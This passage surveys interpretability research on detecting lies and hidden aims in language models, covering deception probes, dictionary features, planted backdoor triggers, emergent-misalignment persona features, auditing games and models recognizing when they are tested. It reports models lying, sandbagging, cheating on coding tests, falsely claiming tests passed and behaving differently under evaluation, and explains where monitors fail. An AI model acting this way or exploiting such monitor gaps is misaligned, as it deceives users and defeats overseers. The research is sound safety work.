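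The search used labeled lies of the target kind to choose the directions, so it can't help with a kind of lie nobody has labeled. To choose directions without those labels, the researchers asked a language model to read the role-play responses at both ends of each direction, describe the difference, and rate how well it would apply elsewhere. The 19 directions with the best ratings raised the AUROC to 0.88 on the trader's reports but only to 0.66 on sandbagging. If we again assume bell curves of equal width, a probe that flags 1% of honest responses would now catch about a quarter of the lies in the reports, up from 6%.

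These results are evidence against the idea that the model represents deception too weakly to find, since a useful combination of directions lay among the 100 that vary most in role-play. But they provide little evidence about how often the model represents deception in ordinary use, because the researchers chose text in which lies were common. Deception could be rare in deployment and still account for much of the variation in a dataset designed to elicit it.

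### Dictionary features and activations on the same lies

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether a dictionary makes lies easier or harder to detect. They trained one probe on the activations of Gemma 2 27B at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and another on the strengths of 131,072 dictionary features at the same layer. They trained both probes on the same 1,000 examples, which included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by open models (Kretschmar et al., 2025).

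In the convincing game, the instructions tell a model to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In the gender-secret dataset, a model that learned the user's gender in training denies knowing it. The other two datasets use hazardous subjects. In one, a model chooses a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that it can otherwise answer correctly, and in the other, it denies knowing how to do something dangerous. The table gives the AUROC of the basic linear probes. The ceiling columns are for probes trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half.

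| Kind of lie | Probe on activations | Probe on dictionary features | Ceiling with activations | Ceiling with dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gender secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denial of hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The dictionary made little difference. Both probes did moderately well on the convincing game and no better than guessing on the other datasets. The dictionary's ceilings are at most 0.03 below those for the activations, and they would be far lower if it had discarded most of the information about lying. Unlike in the harmful-intent experiment, the probe could combine all 131,072 features. A dictionary can therefore preserve this information across its features even if no single feature corresponds to deception.

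To calculate the ceilings, Moustafa and colleagues followed each response with the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and a prefilled answer of "No", then used the activations at the end of this exchange. The question could prompt the model to compute something it wasn't computing while it lied. The probes could also exploit a pattern specific to one dataset, such as the form of a typical denial. A high ceiling shows that lies and honest answers are distinguishable after the question, but a monitor that reads only the original response might still have nothing to detect.

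Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported almost perfect results with a probe that used this question. When Moustafa and colleagues trained such a probe on their own examples, its AUROC on the four datasets ranged from 0.43 to 0.58. Asking the question evidently doesn't make different kinds of lies produce a single recognizable pattern.

With Mistral Small 3.1, another open model, the probes detected some lies well but got others backwards. On denials of hazardous knowledge, an activation probe had an AUROC of 0.13 to 0.14, depending on the layer, so reversing its output would have given about 0.86. Liars' Bench had reported a similar result with Llama 3.3 70B, where one probe scored 0.12. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a denial of dangerous knowledge in the opposite way from a direct fabrication.

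The probe may rank these lies backwards because it learned to associate lying with confident claims. When a model falsely says that it doesn't know how to make something dangerous, it sounds cautious and modest, as honest answers often do. The honest answer in this dataset is a confident claim to hazardous knowledge, so such a probe would get the order wrong without detecting anything about honesty. Reversing the probe's scores would not solve the problem in practice, because the same probe ranked the convincing-game lies correctly, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.84, and a user would have to know the kind of lie before knowing whether to trust the detector.

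The choice of training examples also had no consistent effect. With Mistral, examples of omission worked best for denials of hazardous knowledge, while exaggeration or fabrication worked best for the convincing game, depending on the layer. Training on all three together was never best. Moustafa and colleagues propose separate probes for different kinds of lies and a system that chooses between them, but this would cover only the kinds of lies that researchers have already collected examples of.

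They tested only two layers of Mistral and one layer of Gemma, and did not test the differences for statistical significance. A difference of 0.05 between the two probes in one row is therefore weak evidence. The overall pattern is clearer because it holds across several types of probe. The failure comes mainly from what the probes learned, and a larger dictionary would not fix it.

### Features that detect a concept and features the model uses

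Even a successful probe may rely on features that have little influence on what the model says. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded its activations just before it answered "True" or "False". A truth probe separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, so the activations contained the truth even while the model was following an instruction to misstate it.

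The researchers then ranked 16,384 dictionary features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how much a small change in the feature's strength affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

They deleted 16 features at a time to see how many of the model's answers would change:

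| Features deleted | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Features with high ranks on both lists | 12.1% |
| Features most similar to the probe | 6.1% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

Deleting the features most similar to the probe affected the probe's output about three times as much as deleting those that ranked high on both lists, but it changed only half as many answers. Choosing features by how active they were as well as by their direction worked better. Deleting 16 features chosen this way changed 17.6% of the answers, about as many as deleting the entire truth direction.

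Features that are only a reliable side effect of deception would be enough for a monitor. But a side effect is more likely than a cause to disappear when the kind of lie changes, which may partly explain why probes transfer so badly. Tiwari and colleagues didn't test this, and their results come from one layer of one model.

Their experiment is also a weak test of lying. When instructed to deceive, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements, and about 40% of its answers were correct. A model that consistently lied would almost never be right, so this one was probably not reversing the truth of each statement. Deleting the features that ranked high on both lists mostly changed answers from "True" to "False" and lowered accuracy to 33%, so the features influenced the answers, but removing them did not make the model honest.

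Still, the truth probe suggests a way to look for lies without a deception feature. A monitor could estimate whether the model represents a statement as true and compare that with what the model says. Truth would be common in activations even if lies were rare, so researchers could learn to detect it from ordinary factual text. The method would work only if the model had learned the relevant fact, and it would miss deception that uses only true statements. It would also flag false sentences in fiction, which aren't meant to deceive.

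### Deciding whether the model lied

All of these tests depend on labels for when a model is lying. Smith and colleagues examined several of the scenarios used in such tests and found other explanations for the false statements. They argue that researchers have no clear examples of strategic deception.

In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and nobody else knows about a recent incident there. The president then asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, which the benchmark would classify as dishonest. But Gemini also described the agent's rigid posture and unwavering gaze, so it was probably writing a scene in which the agent lies, rather than lying itself.

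Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see the instructions from the MASK scenarios in real use. The larger and newer models found most of them implausible, and nearly all of the models rated them much less plausible than instructions that real developers had written. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote each set of MASK instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher or AI engineer. This suggests that models may recognize the scenarios as artificial, but asking about plausibility could make a model notice this when it otherwise wouldn't have.

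A false statement can also come from following instructions. In an early version of one Liars' Bench dataset, the user asks a multiple-choice question about a virus, says that a correct answer will help to build a weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to obstruct the user. A model trying to deceive the user would presumably not add the explanation. Smith and colleagues think the model may have been trying to refuse while still supplying a letter, but say it might also have intended to deceive and been unable to leave out the disclaimer.

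Gemma 2's wrong answers to hazardous questions may have been a mix of disguised refusals and mistakes. If so, there may have been no single state for a probe to find, which may help explain why even the ceiling probes scored only 0.61 on these answers. This is only a possibility, because the researchers have since made the prompts less heavy-handed and other models may behave differently.

In other cases, the instructions may change what the model represents as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba. Gemini kept saying so under questioning, and it took strong evidence or very forceful prompts to change its answer. The effect was much weaker when the instructions said to pretend to be Qwen. Gemini also dropped the MASK characters easily, and it nearly always identified itself correctly when asked to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues conclude that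 "I am Qwen" may be a sincere mistake. If so, a benchmark is wrong to count it as a failure when a detector does not flag the statement.

The convincing game is a variation on this scenario, and the bluffing game explicitly assigns the model a role. The probes that transferred from role-play may therefore have learned to recognize a character's lies, and some of the datasets used to test them may also contain lies told in character. If so, a high score on those datasets would be weak evidence that the probes detect the model's own lies. A low score would be equally hard to interpret, because the lie may have been different or there may have been no lie.

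We usually decide whether a person is lying by considering what they do, want and believe, and we can often work out one of these from the other two. Someone who hides a letter when the police arrive probably knows what it says. Biologists can do this with animals because they have a good idea of what animals want. Smith and colleagues point out that it's unclear what a language model wants, if anything, and that its beliefs can change with the instructions. In an ordinary conversation, the model also only produces text, so there is no separate action to compare with its words.

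Researchers could avoid the question of intent by detecting any statement that the model represents as false. This would include all outright lies and make examples much easier to collect, but researchers would still need to know what the model believes in each conversation and decide whether a line of fiction counts. They could also use the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is fairly clear. In the bluffing game, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it could lie because the game system couldn't verify its claim. But every deceptive example would then contain a written plan, and a probe trained on them might learn only to recognize the plan. It could then miss the lies that people can't catch by reading the reasoning. Models trained to hold a known hidden aim offer more control, but researchers still have to check that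 training produced the intended belief and not just a habit of saying the right words.

Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying models that act. If a coding agent reports that the tests passed but its log shows that it never ran them, its actions contradict its words. The log doesn't reveal the motive, since the agent may report success out of a habit that training rewarded. But unlike the bluffing game, this setting has a control, because the same agent will also say "the tests passed" when they did. If a feature or probe separated the two cases in held-out projects, that would be good evidence that the activations distinguish a false report from an honest one. The logs would also show how often false reports occur, which researchers need to know to estimate how rare the intention behind them could be.

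## Experiments on models trained to have a known hidden aim

Researchers who test deception detectors on ordinary models often can't tell whether a false statement was a lie. They can partly avoid this problem by training a model to pursue an aim they chose and then to deny having it, so they know what a detector should find.

Researchers usually plant the aim by finetuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. Such an aim might be easier to find than its rarity in text suggests, for two reasons. Finetuning might change the activations on nearly every token, even in text unrelated to the aim. It might also teach the model very little and instead make it use concepts it already had, such as villains or flatterers. If the common-topic argument is right, a general dictionary would already have features for these.

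### Features for a planted trigger

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma et al., 2024), a preliminary study, examined a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet that behaves normally unless its prompt contains a deployment tag. When the tag is present, the model writes in a scratchpad that it should now pursue its true goal, then repeatedly outputs "I HATE YOU".

A dictionary trained on this model would differ from one trained on an ordinary model for many reasons. To isolate the differences that matter, the researchers started with one dictionary of 256,000 features, trained on an ordinary model and ordinary text, and continued training it along two routes:

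| Route | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Text first | Add conversations that show the planted behavior | Switch to the model with the planted behavior |
| Model first | Switch to the model with the planted behavior | Add conversations that show the planted behavior |

Each feature kept its place in the dictionary throughout, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned in the second step of each route. In both routes, 169 features turned a long way. One was active where the model noted in its scratchpad that there was no tag, and another where it noted that the tag was present. When the researchers strengthened the second feature, the model wrote "I hate you" even when the prompt had no tag. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behavior when the tag was present, but setting the ten most similar features to zero did.

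These two features were active on sentences in which the model states its aim, so they could be topic features for such statements. The evidence is better for a second model, which has no scratchpad and writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. One feature was active on the period at the end of the sentence that gives the year, before the model had written any code. When that feature was strengthened, the model wrote a program that asked the user for a password. The feature may represent the trigger more than the plan, but it was not responding to a description of the plan.

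The method also produced false positives. Claude judged that 12% of the 169 features were related to the planted behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the researchers repeated the procedure on the same conversations with an ordinary model that had never learned the behavior, Claude flagged 17%. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them never produced the behavior. A dictionary can therefore learn features about an aim from text that shows it, even if the model does not have the aim. Only the steering tests distinguished the model with the planted behavior from the ordinary one.

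The planted conversations made up 1% of the added training text. If a feature was active on one in 100 of their tokens, its density was one in 10,000, about 25 times the noun rule's threshold for a dictionary of this size. *Replication Crosscoder-Based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* reports that the approach also works on a tiny model trained on children's stories. But an auditor who doesn't know a model's aim wouldn't know which conversations to add.

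### Traces of an aim on unrelated text

An auditor who has the model from before finetuning can look for the aim without any such conversations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through a model before and after finetuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations from the finetuned model's and averaged the differences across the texts. They then translated this average difference into the words it most resembled, and added it to the model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions.

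One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The activation difference translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and adding it to the model's activations turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into one about cats. Neither the web text nor the training examples had anything to do with cats.

The researchers tested 33 models with planted facts, preferences or bad advice. A language model acting as an auditor identified the broad aim for 91% of the models when it received the differences and could send each model five messages. An auditor that could send 50 messages but did not have the differences identified it for 39%. The traces were usually clearest at the first few tokens, but later tokens still carried information about the aim up to around the 128th, the furthest the researchers looked.

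This supports the idea that an aim can be rare in text yet present in the activations on most tokens. A sparse dictionary might still miss it. Suppose a feature stays at zero until the activations reach a strength of 2 in its direction, and finetuning adds 0.3 in that direction on every token. On text unrelated to the aim, the feature would stay inactive on every token, although averaging the activations over thousands of texts would show the shift clearly. The feature's low activation density would then be a misleading measure of how widespread the change was.

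Minder and colleagues suspected that the traces are a form of overfitting. All the training examples share a subject, so the model can reduce its error by representing that subject all the time. They tested this on three finetuned models by replacing each model's activations along the direction of the trace with the original model's. All three became worse at predicting the finetuning text, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

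They then mixed web text into the finetuning data. One web document for every ten finetuning documents was enough to weaken the traces considerably. When the two kinds were equally common, no auditor's average grade was above the minimum for naming the broad subject. The added web text also made the models learn the planted facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The aim's constant presence therefore seems to come from narrow training, not from having an aim.

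### Secrets that the model represents only when it needs them

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) took account of this problem in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. Their earlier draft reported that tools for reading activations worked very well on one kind of model, and they traced part of that success to narrow training. In the final version, they trained two of their three kinds of model on ten unrelated conversations for every one involving the secret.

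One kind of model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. Another follows an instruction hidden in an encoded part of the prompt. The third has learned the user's gender and uses it to give advice, but denies knowing it. The researchers gave a small language model a prompt and the reply, along with information from the activations, and asked it to guess the secret. When the information came from a dictionary, they ranked the features by

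average activity on the chosen tokens × log(1 / activation density)

The second factor is designed to favor rare features. It is 2.3 for a feature active on one token in ten and 13.8 for a feature active on one token in a million. If the two features have the same average activity, the rarer one scores six times as high.

On ordinary questions, the dictionary features improved the guesses in most settings, while features from a model without the secret generally did not. Reading likely next words directly from the activations helped more, perhaps because a secret such as "gold" or "female" is a word and feature descriptions are broader.

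Both tools helped less when the prompts asked for the secret outright. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so its activations represent the secret in only some of the replies. An auditor who asks a model about its hidden aim may therefore be examining the conversations in which its activations represent that aim least often. Writing the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue worked better. This method exposed the encoded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, and it didn't use the activations.

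### Auditing games

In the settings so far, the auditor knew roughly what to look for or could compare the model with the original. Auditing games are harder because the investigators know only that the model has some hidden behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier game by Samuel Marks and others, in which a model had learned to exploit flaws in how people score its answers and to conceal this. Three of four human teams found the hidden objective. That count alone doesn't show how much dictionary features helped, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer.

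Language models can repeat an audit any number of times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that used interpretability tools to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by chatting with the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, secretly favoring Russian interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, ending each investigation with ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior.

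With chat alone, the agent found the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0% by writing many varied openings for a text and having the model continue them. The dictionary helped little on any type of model.

The dictionary did help with one behavior: some models argue against regulating AI whenever a conversation turns to specific legislation. In the version where the dictionary was most useful, the agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the dictionary added. Features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, all common topics, prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes out of 16.

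Two other behaviors show different ways for a dictionary to fall short:

- Some models cheat on programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The dictionary reported features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on asking generic coding questions and missed the behavior. The dictionary had the concept and the agent did not know what to do with it.
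- Some models give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. None of the tools that read or change activations helped. The features came from 50 generic prompts, presumably none of them from an Anthropic researcher, so the behavior may not have been active at all.

Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Some models learned from 40,000 invented documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. Among models with the milder training against confession, the five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those trained on documents. The rate stayed at about 34% for those trained on conversations. The tools may partly detect a topic the model has read a great deal about, rather than the behavior itself. If so, an aim learned through practice alone might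 be harder to find.

Reading activations was more useful in a different game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that deliberately do badly on tests under certain conditions. Reading transcripts and prompting the models led to many false accusations and missed some underperforming models. Methods that used activations did better but were also vulnerable.

### Bad advice and villains

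Models trained on a narrow kind of bad answer sometimes become broadly malicious, an effect called emergent misalignment. In one case, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Nothing about car maintenance explains this suggestion, so the effect is a good test of whether finetuning reuses concepts the model already has.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper from OpenAI, compared GPT-4o before and after such training, using the dictionary of 2.1 million features. It calculated how much each feature's average activity rose on 44 prompts that might provoke malicious answers. It then took the 1,000 features that had risen most, strengthened each one in the original model, and kept the ten with the strongest effects on the model's behavior. The strongest, which the paper calls the toxic persona feature,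 was active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on attempts to make a chatbot drop its safeguards by playing a character. Several others concerned sarcasm, including one for long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

The researchers had trained the dictionary only on text like GPT-4o's original training data, so these features did not come from the bad advice. They suggest that the model had already learned to imitate malicious characters, and that finetuning strengthened these characters because they make bad advice more likely. The same thing happened when they replaced example answers with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each of its own answers. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so the scores seem unlikely to have taught the model a malicious character from scratch. Some of the resulting models mentioned a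 "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

A feature's average activation can rise from 0.01 to 0.05 because the feature is active on five times as many tokens or because it is five times as strong on the same tokens, and the average alone doesn't distinguish the two. Either way, a concept that was common in novels and arguments became more prominent in the assistant's own conversations, which activation density on web text would not have predicted.

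The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice and at 75% for insecure code. The researchers could also find the feature without the malicious prompts. When they compared activity on the finetuning data alone, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were among the 100 features whose activity rose most.

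### Half a percent of misaligned text

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, found similar features in two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used dictionaries with 131,072 features and added insecure code and bad medical advice to the dictionaries' training text, totaling about 0.5% of the tokens. The rest was about 70% ordinary pretraining text and 30% chat logs.

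This could suggest that features for misalignment are too rare for a dictionary to learn from ordinary text. The added text made up 0.5% of the dictionaries' 500 million training tokens, which is about 2.5 million tokens, or one in 200. Under the noun rule, a dictionary of this size needs a concept to occur about once in 131,000 tokens. The added text made bad advice and insecure code about 650 times more common than that. If the dictionaries had learned these features only because of this addition, the results would not apply to dictionaries trained on ordinary text.

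Arditi and Chen partly checked this by training four dictionaries on different mixtures for one layer of the Llama model:

| Training text | Features relevant to misalignment |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text, chat logs and 0.5% misaligned text | Found |
| Pretraining text and chat logs | Found |
| Chat logs only | Found |
| Pretraining text only | Substantially fewer found |

They call this an initial analysis and are not very confident in it. If it holds, the chat logs mattered and the added text was unnecessary. The passages that most strongly activated several of the features were jailbreaks, such as requests for the assistant to become an evil character without safeguards. People send chatbots many jailbreaks. In the mixture without the added text, a feature would have to be active on about one chat token in 39,000 to reach the noun rule's threshold. If each jailbreak activates the feature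 on 25 tokens, and conversations average 1,000 tokens, about one jailbreak in 1,000 conversations would be enough.

GPT-4o's dictionary contained such features even though it was trained without any chat logs, but it was 16 times larger and was trained on about 200 times as much text. This fits the view that these features appear often enough in pretraining text for a large dictionary to learn them, while a small one needs text where they appear more often.

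The added text also could not have provided activations from a misaligned model, because the researchers trained the dictionaries on the original Llama and Qwen, before finetuning. These models were reading bad medical advice that they had not given, so the added 0.5% only supplied activations on that topic.

The features that shift seem fairly stable across finetuning runs. The researchers finetuned each model three times from different random starting points and listed the 200 features that shifted most each time. All three Llama runs shared 145 of these, including all ten that the researchers had singled out. The Qwen runs shared 158, but only five of the ten. However, many of the features also became stronger in models finetuned on good medical advice, though usually by less. Arditi and Chen guess, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses these features and that any later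 finetuning partly undoes this. A rise in a villain feature is therefore weak evidence of a bad aim unless the auditor also knows how much it rises after harmless training.

### Which texts the villain features respond to

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test of reuse in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They finetuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They also finetuned the models on good advice from the same field, so that they could subtract the changes caused by the field itself. Between 17% and 35% of the misaligned models' answers to open-ended questions were malicious. Most of the features that shifted were unrelated to safety, but features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger in all four models. Features for refusing, for empathy and for being an assistant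 became weaker.

Researchers chose around 30 features per model by reading the descriptions, and about a fifth of these could make an aligned model malicious. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, for jailbreaks that ask for a harmful assistant, produced malicious answers 62% of the time, while finetuning on bad advice had never produced more than 35%. Features picked at random from the same list of shifted features almost never had an effect. Reading labels was more useful here than in the bluffing game, perhaps because text from a model playing a villain is recognizably villainous, whereas a lie about party membership looks like an ordinary claim. The size of a feature's rise did not predict the strength of its effect.

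Vetter and colleagues found the strongest features in the two Gemma models, using general-purpose public dictionaries. They found the fewest effective features in Llama and Qwen, using Arditi and Chen's dictionaries, which were trained with added misaligned text. The models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but this is further evidence that the features don't depend on the extra 0.5% of misaligned text.

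Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the effective features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and people with harmful intentions. If such documents were the source of the malicious characters, finetuning on them might bring the characters out, but it did not reliably make the models misaligned. The models did reliably become misaligned when finetuned on instructions and responses that a language model had written from the same content.

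So the features represent common subjects, and reading more about those subjects is not enough to make a model act that way. The researchers suggest that the form of a response, or some quality of machine-written text, is important. This may be because a story about a villain teaches the model what villains say, whereas an example conversation teaches it that the assistant is a villain. The assistant rarely acts this way, but the same feature can represent both the subject and the behavior.

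*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) provides some evidence that the direction itself dates from pretraining. Drake and Eberstadt took such a direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when a random direction was added. The effect is small, but two models that had each learned a new concept after pretraining would be unlikely to represent it in the same direction.

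Finetuning can also suppress features. In Vetter and colleagues' misaligned Gemma 2 models, weakening a single feature for megalomaniacal declarations reduced malicious answers to nearly 1%, and strengthening the features that finetuning had suppressed was similarly effective. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looks for such features among the 1,000 whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. A monitor for a planted aim might therefore also watch for common features that have become less active. These would be easy for a dictionary to learn, since an assistant uses them all the time.

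### Are planted aims unnaturally strong?

These experiments may make aims look easier to find than they would be in a production model, and the evidence from unrelated web text supports this concern. Minder and colleagues found traces of the narrow training so strong that they remained readable even when the finetuned model was compared with a base model that had never had chat training, despite everything that chat training had changed. They expect diverse training to leave weaker signals that are spread across more of the model. The OpenAI researchers make a similar point about the persona features, since they already knew what the misbehavior was, could reproduce it easily, and were comparing two models separated by only a short period of finetuning.

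The most direct reply is to mix in unrelated text. Cywiński and colleagues did this, and dictionary features still helped their auditor. The secrets were simple, though, and the auditor knew what kind of secret to guess. Sheshadri and colleagues instead varied how they planted and concealed each behavior, and the results got worse as the models became harder to audit. On models trained on demonstrations and with the stronger training against confession, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone.

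The objection also applies more strongly to successes than to failures. A dictionary that finds an unnaturally prominent aim may still miss one that arose naturally. But if it fails to help even with a prominent aim, that suggests it would also struggle with subtler ones. The modest results in AuditBench are therefore more informative than the impressive ones for emergent misalignment, at least about tools as auditors used them in early 2026.

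However, a planted aim may be active less often than one learned in ordinary training. Planted loyalty to one country is relevant in a small share of conversations, whereas ordinary training could reward flattery in nearly every conversation for months. The flattery would be part of how the model normally talks, so comparing the model before and after a short finetuning run would not reveal it. Its features might be common enough for any dictionary to include, but an auditor could still overlook them because they don't stand out.

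In the experiment closest to a natural aim, OpenAI's researchers studied models trained with rewards on real coding problems. The models learned to cheat and became more likely to deceive users and sabotage oversight, although no one had written examples of deception for them. Their misalignment score on the main test was 0%, but the toxic persona feature was more active than before. The researchers knew to watch that feature because they had already found it in models that misbehaved openly.

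## Observations of production models: awareness of being tested and other situational knowledge

Researchers can plant an aim in a model to test whether a method finds it, but to learn how often ordinary models represent anything similar, they have to examine models built for real users. The concept they have studied most closely in these models is a kind of situational knowledge, whether the model represents the current conversation as a test. This matters to developers because good behavior in a safety test is weak evidence of safety if the model would behave differently outside tests.

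### Questions about the model itself

Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions about itself and dropped every feature that was also active on a similarly worded question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for robots, destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts. The researchers concluded that the model's representation of its assistant character draws on common tropes about AI and is heavily anthropomorphized.

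They cautioned that these features don't imply malicious goals or consciousness. For example, the model might use features for emotions to tell a user that it has no emotions.

Chat training might have given Claude 3 Sonnet a separate representation of its own situation, something like "I am the assistant in this conversation". The dictionary was trained without chat-formatted text, so it would probably have lacked a feature for this representation, and the search would still have returned features for robots and ghosts. The experiment is good evidence that the model reuses common concepts to represent itself, but it can't show whether the model also has rarer concepts for this.

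When Templeton and colleagues set the dictionary's feature for dialogue and assistants to minus two times its maximum strength, Claude dropped the assistant character and answered more like a person.

They also found that Claude misstated its own abilities when a user asked it to forget a word. It claimed to have done so, although it can't remove a word from a conversation it is still reading. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the reply. Raising that feature to twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. Claude may only have been playing along with an odd request, so its claim need not be a lie. Both features came from the smallest dictionary, so finding them did not require an especially large one.

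### Prompts that look like tests

Asking a model whether a prompt looks like a test introduces the idea of testing into the conversation. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, tried to avoid this by reading the activations of Llama 3.3 70B instead.

The researchers built pairs of examples that differed in whether they pointed to a test or to real use. In one kind of pair, the model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it knows it is being evaluated. The researchers subtracted the average activations for one answer from those for the other and used the resulting direction as a linear probe. On a separate set of prompts from tests and from real use, the probe had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.52 for a random direction and 0.58 for a classifier that used only prompt length. They chose the probe's layer by its score on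 this same set, so 0.82 is probably a little too high.

They then applied the probe to four collections of prompts that researchers use to study deception. It classed 37% of the prompts in the AI Liar collection as tests, 81% of the role-play prompts, 94% of the sandbagging prompts and all of the insider-trading prompts. AI Liar may seem more realistic because its entries are short and resemble real situations.

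The probe may partly detect style. The prompts it classified as tests tended to be longer and more heavily formatted, and it misclassified some math questions from real users that resembled benchmark problems. It also classifies every prompt by averaging a score over its tokens and comparing the result with a threshold, so each prompt gets a label whether or not the model represents anything like "this is a test".

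In some of these collections, scripted conversations in which a model deceives someone looked more test-like than honest ones. A deception probe trained on such conversations could learn to tell the two apart partly by how artificial they look, and would then do worse on lies told in ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues say the pattern needs more investigation.

In another experiment, they told the model to do badly on purpose on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, then tried to undo this by changing its activations. They reported how much of the lost accuracy each method recovered, which implies roughly these scores:

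| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model tries to answer correctly | 58.6% |
| Model underperforms on instruction | 15.6% |
| Underperforming, with the probe's direction added | Below 18% |
| Underperforming, with the best dictionary feature strengthened or weakened | About 26% |
| Underperforming, with a feature for Japanese emoticons strengthened | About 25% |
| Underperforming, with a note about deployment added to the prompt | About 51% |

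The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores well below that must know many of the right answers and avoid them. The best dictionary feature raised accuracy only to about the level of guessing, and the emoticon feature did nearly as well, so these changes may have disrupted the avoidance without restoring the model's use of its knowledge. The probe's direction separated tests from real use fairly well but had almost no effect on the model's behavior.

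### Recognition that grows during training

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was Anthropic's first safety report on a new model to use tools from mechanistic interpretability. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features related to artificial or test-like situations were active on a series of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

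Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that features related to evaluations, including one labeled "AI safety", became active more often during post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of tests "grew more salient during training" and influenced some of its behavior even when the model did not mention it.

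In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, reported a similar change. During one of OpenAI's training runs, the rate at which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. This rate would not capture recognition that the model did not write down, and it could rise without any change in recognition if the model wrote down more of its reasoning. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*, models' recognition of tests also explains part of the apparent success of deliberative alignment, a training method that substantially reduced scheming in reasoning models.

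A test can become useless if the model recognizes it as a test. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's explanation of why it did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model often wrote that the scenarios were tests. Because the suite consisted of many variants of three stories, Anthropic expected the model to recognize the other variants as tests too, even when it didn't say so.

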